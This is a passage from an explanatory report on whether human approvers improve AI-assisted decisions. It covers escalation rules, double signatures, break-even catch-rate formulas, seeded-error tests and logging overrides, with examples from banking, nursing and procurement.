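| Fixed rule, such as "contract involves customer data" | A listed feature of the case | Problems nobody listed |
| The approver's doubt | That she is out of her depth or something is wrong | Errors that look right to her |
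| The system's uncertainty | Nothing, if the system passes the case on itself | Mistakes the system makes confidently |

Fixed escalation rules, such as NHS 111's rule about three "not sure" answers, suit non-experts best. Their main drawback is that they send the expert many cases that don't need escalating.

Reviewers' doubts can prompt escalation in situations that no rule anticipates, but reviewers often don't doubt an output that is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had altered. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They noticed 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it didn't, but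 their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy. Escalating only when the reviewer had doubts would have missed many of these mistakes.

A system's uncertainty estimates are useful only to the extent that they identify its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. In a queue of 200 cases, that means 78 reviews for one and 59 for the other. An organisation that compares the two products only on accuracy would miss this difference.

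When the system escalates an uncertain case to a person, it should probably withhold its answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people more accurate when the top one was right but did not meaningfully help them when it was wrong.

Withholding advice can also leave a non-expert without help. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that sometimes stayed silent. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while others tended to accept less. The AI stayed silent at random and its advice was always sound, so the experiment isolates people's reaction to selective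 advice. It suggests that a bank should send uncertain cases to a specialist instead of leaving the adviser to decide alone.

Reviewing only the cases the system flags is risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did so by adding ordinary review of other cases. When it flagged all of those errors, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. The simulation depends on assumed rates, but it supports using several criteria for escalation and reviewing some cases that meet none of them.

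Somebody must also be available for the escalated cases. If the risk analyst with 90 files escalates the nine difficult ones, a specialist needs three hours a day for her cases alone. The organisation must decide what happens to cases while they wait, since some are too urgent for a queue, as the NHS 111 call about meningitis was.

### A second signature

Some organisations require two approvals for risky cases. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 40% of errors, together they catch 64%. But each may look less carefully because the other will also check. If each then catches only 20%, together they catch 36%, less than the 40% caught by one reviewer who felt fully responsible. Two reviewers catch more than that one only if each still catches at least about 23%. If either reviewer can reject a case, wrong overrides can also accumulate.

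A second reviewer who sees an earlier approval may treat it as evidence that someone has checked the file, while the first reviewer relies on the second to catch mistakes. The Centro directors were in the second reviewer's position when they approved accounts that finance staff and auditors had already passed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes routine breast screening, in which two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently and arbitration settles disagreements. A company can copy this by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has recorded hers. However, both reviewers can still make the same mistake if they start from the same AI summary.

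When the second signer lacks the skill to judge the whole case, dividing the work makes more sense. The purchasing manager could sign to confirm that the price, dates and deliverables match the deal, and the lawyer could sign to confirm that the liability terms are acceptable. Each then knows which errors only they are checking for.

### Watching the system across many cases

The heart-sound trial suggests that organizations shouldn't rely mainly on approvers to notice when a system starts to fail. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to do this because they can track changes over many patients. A doctor with ten recordings probably won't notice that the share of abnormal readings has doubled, but someone who sees a week of results might.

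Gaube and colleagues include this division of labour in their oversight framework. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others monitor the system's performance over days or weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. The framework also separates three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and producing better decisions than either the person or the system could alone. A call handler who can switch to a paper procedure during a breakdown meets the first goal, even if she could never meet the third.

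Monitoring over weeks is too slow to catch some failures, so approvers need a way to report patterns as well as single cases. A night nurse who sees three strange urgency levels in an hour needs to reach someone on duty with the authority to switch the tool off.

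## How to measure whether the sign-off improves decisions

To find out whether its approvers improve the final decisions, an organisation has to count both the system's mistakes they correct and the new mistakes they add. Monitoring the system alone measures only how often the system is wrong.

### The break-even point

For a yes-or-no decision, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the approver's catch rate and *f* her false override rate. On average, review removes *e* × *c* errors per case and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review helps only if:

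*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

Suppose an approver catches 40% of wrong recommendations and overturns 3% of right ones. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 20 errors and adds 28.5, so the organisation would make fewer mistakes without her. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, she corrects 40 errors and adds 27, so her review helps. She corrects as many errors as she adds when the system is wrong about 7% of the time.

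| System's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Errors added | Required *c*/*f*, equal costs | Required *c*/*f* if a missed error costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | 19 | 6.3 |
| 2% | 8 | 29.4 | 49 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 4 | 29.7 | 99 | 33 |

Her ratio is about 13. At an error rate of 1%, she would need a ratio of 99. To reach that while still catching 40% of errors, she could overturn only about one correct recommendation in 250.

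Mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If missing an error is three times as harmful as a wrong override, the 20 errors she catches at a 5% error rate prevent as much harm as 60 wrong overrides would cause, far more than the 28.5 she adds. Her review is then worthwhile before counting its cost, but at a 2% error rate it would still do more harm than good.

The cost of her time can outweigh the gain from her review. Suppose a missed error costs €300 and a wrong override costs €100. At a 5% error rate, her review saves €6,000 and loses €2,850 over 1,000 cases, a net gain of €3.15 per case. If each review takes five minutes and her time costs €40 an hour, the bank spends €3.33 per case, which is more than it gains.

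*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for such cases, on the simpler assumption that every error costs the same. Review is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of error by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. If a review costs €3.33 and an error loses €300, the review must lower the chance of error by more than 1.1 percentage points. If an error loses only €30, the reduction must be more than 11 points, which is impossible if the system is wrong only 5% of the time. A bank may therefore be right to review its large loans and not its small ones, even if the same system recommends both.

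### Why the catch rate may fall as systems improve

The table assumes that the approver is equally good at catching errors whatever the system's accuracy. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from test results. Recruiters worked either alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The analysis covers the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

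| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| How often recruiters followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more and spent less time on each application. Their decisions were about 11 percentage points less accurate than the AI's own recommendations, while recruiters with the weaker AI were roughly as accurate as that AI.

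Dell’Acqua doesn't report catch rates, but the averages imply them. If the AI is right in a share *A* of yes-or-no cases, people are right in a share *H* and they follow the AI in a share *r*, then:

*c* = ½ + (*H* − *r*) / (2 × (1 − *A*))

This gives a catch rate of about 95% with the weaker AI and 52% with the better one. The false override rate also fell, from about 31% to 22%. A catch rate of 95% is surprisingly high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the direction of the change is more believable than the exact figures.

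Less effort may not be the only reason for the fall. A better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones may be harder to notice. Recruiters with the 85% AI also spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI took unusually long.

The paper's headline claim, that people decide less accurately with a better AI, has weaker support. The two groups made correct decisions at similar rates, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The difference was borderline significant only on a ten-point scale that also factored in recruiters' confidence.

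So the trial is a poor reason to buy a worse system. Suppose a bank's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and the share of errors its approver catches falls from 40% to 20%, while she still overturns 3% of correct recommendations. The new system is an improvement, because wrong decisions per 1,000 cases fall from 87 to 68.5. But her review prevented a net 13 wrong decisions with the old system and adds a net 18.5 with the new one, so the bank should reconsider the sign-off.

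### Corrections that miss the largest errors

An approver can also make many corrections and still miss the errors that matter. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test. Each participant received estimates for 20 pupils, from an algorithm or another person. The estimates were typically off by 15 to 20 percentile points. About a third of the participants had to submit them unchanged. The others could adjust them, and did so 63% of the time.

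The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't adjust the estimates. Participants adjusted 64% of the more accurate estimates, but only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 points. When they changed one of the worst estimates, they changed it by less than they changed the others. They were still more confident in their predictions than the people who couldn't adjust the estimates.

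Participants were given the same nine facts about each pupil as the algorithm, so they often had no way to recognise a large error. Nothing in those facts would have identified a pupil who did far better than his profile suggested. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about approvers who have soft information the algorithm lacks. It does show why an organisation shouldn't count edits as evidence of good review and should measure the catch rate separately for its most serious errors.

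### Comparing the approver with the system alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems tested, much as an approver does.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on which one that was:

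- When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46.
- When the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

In the same study, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was right 73% of the time on its own. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was also right 73% of the time on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

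The researchers have since built an automated successor that covers only generative AI. The October 2026 edition, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), draws on 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from far fewer experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

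To judge the sign-off in a pilot, a company has to compare the final decisions with what the tool recommended. If it instead compares approvers who use the new tool with staff who worked without it, it will probably find an improvement and credit the sign-off, even though the improvement may come entirely from the tool.

A non-expert approver usually falls in the group where adding a person made results worse on average, because the system is better at the task than she is. She may still improve decisions, since results varied greatly between experiments and she may know things the system doesn't, as the Chinese loan officers did after meeting each borrower. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was only a correlation.

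### A minimum accuracy for nursing tools

A hospital might prefer to set a minimum accuracy for the tool and worry less about the approver. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, calculates such minimums with a simulation that multiplies how often the tool is wrong by how often nurses follow it. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and a new nurse facing a complex case follows it 94% of the time, the final error rate is 9.4%.

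| | Tool accuracy needed for under 10% errors | For under 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| New nurse, complex task | 89% | 78% |
| Nurse with ten years' experience, simple task | 81% | 54% |

The numbers are illustrative. The estimate of how reliance grows with accuracy comes from three experiments in which members of the public predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity instead of measuring them.

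The simulation also assumes that a nurse who departs from the tool is always right, which means that review can never do harm. A second version drops this assumption. If nurses follow the tool in a share *R* of cases, the tool's accuracy is *A* and their own accuracy is *p*, then:

final error rate = *R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *p*)

The final error rate is lower than the tool's own only if the reviewer's accuracy without the tool (*p*) is higher than the tool's accuracy (*A*). Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, and a nurse who is right 80% of the time without it follows it in 94% of cases. The final error rate is 10.6%, slightly higher than the tool's 10%.

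The people who classified birds were more accurate with the AI's help than either they or the AI were alone, because they followed the AI more when it was right. The formula leaves out this selectivity, so it implies that a non-expert could never improve on a better system. The catch rate and false override rate measure selectivity directly, so a hospital that wants to know whether its nurses' approvals help has to measure both.

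Tajima's simulation is a useful counterpoint to Dell'Acqua. In it, reliance grows by only about two points for every ten-point gain in accuracy, so the final error rate keeps falling as the tool improves.

### Testing approvers with seeded errors

The quickest way to estimate a catch rate is to place known mistakes among real cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about checking AI-written software, recommends tracking how many of these seeded errors reviewers catch over time. A test for a bank, hospital or purchasing department could work like this:

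1. Collect old cases in which the system was wrong and the right answer is now clear. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot.
2. Add old cases in which the system was right, so that an old case isn't a sign of an error.
3. Put both into the ordinary queue, and have the software stop any decision on them from taking effect.
4. Let someone outside the team keep the list. Tell approvers that the test exists, but not which cases belong to it.
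5. Record what each approver decided, how long she took and whether she escalated. Count escalation separately from a correction.
6. Tell approvers afterwards what they missed.

A hospital shouldn't put a wrong urgency level on a real patient's record. It can run the test on past patients in a training session, but nurses who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully, so the result is likely to be an upper limit.

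Seeded errors also can't test what an approver learns by talking to people. In the severance case, the bank adviser's most useful contribution was asking why the income had stopped, which a test using old files would have missed. The method suits risk analysts and purchasing managers better, because they work mainly from documents.

The number of seeded errors needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of *d* at the usual 95% confidence level, the number is:

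*n* = 1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) / *d*²

The number of seeded errors needed is largest when the catch rate is 50%. At that rate, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 seeded errors, and a margin of five points requires about 384. To meet 96 errors in ordinary work at a 2% error rate, approvers would have to review about 4,800 cases, and an expert would have to recheck those cases to find out which recommendations were wrong.

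If one file in 100 contains a seeded error, a test with 96 seeded errors needs 9,600 files. Five analysts who each review 55 files a day would take about seven weeks. Seeding more errors per 100 files would be faster, but people notice errors more readily when they are common, so the test would overstate how well the approvers catch errors in normal work.

A manager should use these numbers to assess a team and shouldn't rank individual staff on them. For example, an analyst who catches 9 of 20 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 45%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%.

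### Matching overrides to outcomes

Seeded errors are of little use for measuring how often reviewers override correct recommendations. This false override rate needs a more precise estimate than the catch rate because most recommendations are right. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, misestimating the catch rate by ten points changes the result by five errors per 1,000 cases, while misestimating the false override rate by one point changes it by 9.5.

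To measure a false override rate of 3% to within one point, the organisation needs about 1,100 correct recommendations. Experts only have to judge the overrides, which reduces the work. In 1,200 cases with a 5% error rate, the approver from the first example would make about 58 overrides, 24 right and 34 wrong. An expert should judge these without knowing which answer came from the system. The organisation also needs the system's error rate, which it can estimate by having experts check a random sample of all the system's recommendations.

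The log should contain the AI's recommendation, the final decision, the approver's reason and what happened later. Outcomes are the best evidence where they exist. For example, a hospital can look up whether a patient triaged at level 4 needed urgent treatment that night. Where outcomes are missing, as with refused loans, experts have to judge the decision.

The log also makes it possible to compare the override rate with the system's error rate, a check that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests. Someone who never overrides a system with known errors isn't reviewing it. But the check needs enough cases. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a run of 50 files has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and a run of 300 still has a 5% chance.

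Suppose the test finds that approvers caught 38 of 96 seeded errors and wrongly overturned 34 of 1,140 right recommendations. This puts the catch rate between about 30% and 50%, and the false override rate between 2% and 4%. If 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, review could lead to anything from 23 extra errors per 1,000 cases to six fewer. If a missed error and a wrong override are equally harmful, review therefore probably does harm, but might not. If a missed error is three times as harmful, review helps even at the pessimistic end of both ranges, before counting the cost of the review itself. A better estimate of the harm from each kind of mistake would be more useful here than more testing.

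### Time per case and changes over months

Time per case is easy to record and helps to explain the other results. The organisation should compare the median with the time a careful review takes, and look at approvals and overrides separately. A manager who approves 48-page contracts in two minutes each hasn't read them. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because a file can stay open during lunch, and staff who know that their manager monitors review times may leave it open on purpose.

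A good result in the first month may not last. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of seeing an algorithm's advice for the first time from the effect of getting used to it. They also propose measuring what happens when the tool is taken away, since people who have relied on it may decide worse than people who never had it. Their design starts and stops the tool at different times for different people, while some always have it and others never do. The software records its recommendations for researchers even when it hides them from the people making decisions.

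Many trials instead show the same person the AI's advice on some cases and hide it on others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results when experience with the tool changes how people decide without it. A bank that can't run a full trial can at least repeat its seeded-error test every few months and after each major update.

### What to do with the results

An organisation should first check how much time approvers have per case, since training won't help someone who has one minute for a five-minute review. What to change next depends on which AI errors approvers miss and which correct outputs they overturn.

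| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Approvers miss errors they could have checked, such as a wrong price or income figure | Training |
| They miss errors that need expertise, such as clauses that change one another | Escalation by a fixed rule, because they won't notice when to ask |
| They overturn many right recommendations on matters they can't judge | Escalation, with overrides limited to facts they know |
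| They catch errors at first, but fewer each month as reviews get shorter | Fewer cases per person, then a new test |
| Review still adds more harm than it removes after these changes, or costs more than it saves | An end to individual sign-off for that type of case |

Training should probably include feedback on real cases. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do 0.30 better, though that difference could be due to chance. No study had compared the same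 task with and without feedback, so the evidence is promising but not conclusive. Seeded errors are a convenient way to test whether feedback helps, because the organisation can reveal the right answer the same day instead of waiting two years for a loan to default.

The organisation should test escalation separately, because sending a specialist more cases makes the results worse if she overturns too many correct recommendations. It should calculate her catch rate and false override rate for the cases she receives, which are likely to be harder than average.

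An organisation should decide for each type of case whether to end sign-off. A bank might let the system decide small, routine loans and keep approvers for customers with an unexplained gap in their income. It could use the time saved to have experts check a random sample of decisions and to deal with complaints. The bank could also use those checks and complaints to tell whether the error rate had risen enough to make review worthwhile again.

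The law may not allow an organisation to remove the review. A health insurer in California needs a competent clinician for each denial on medical grounds, and a European lender needs a legal basis and safeguards for fully automated refusals. If review does harm but the law requires it, the organisation has to change the reviewer, or the information or time the reviewer gets, and then repeat the test.
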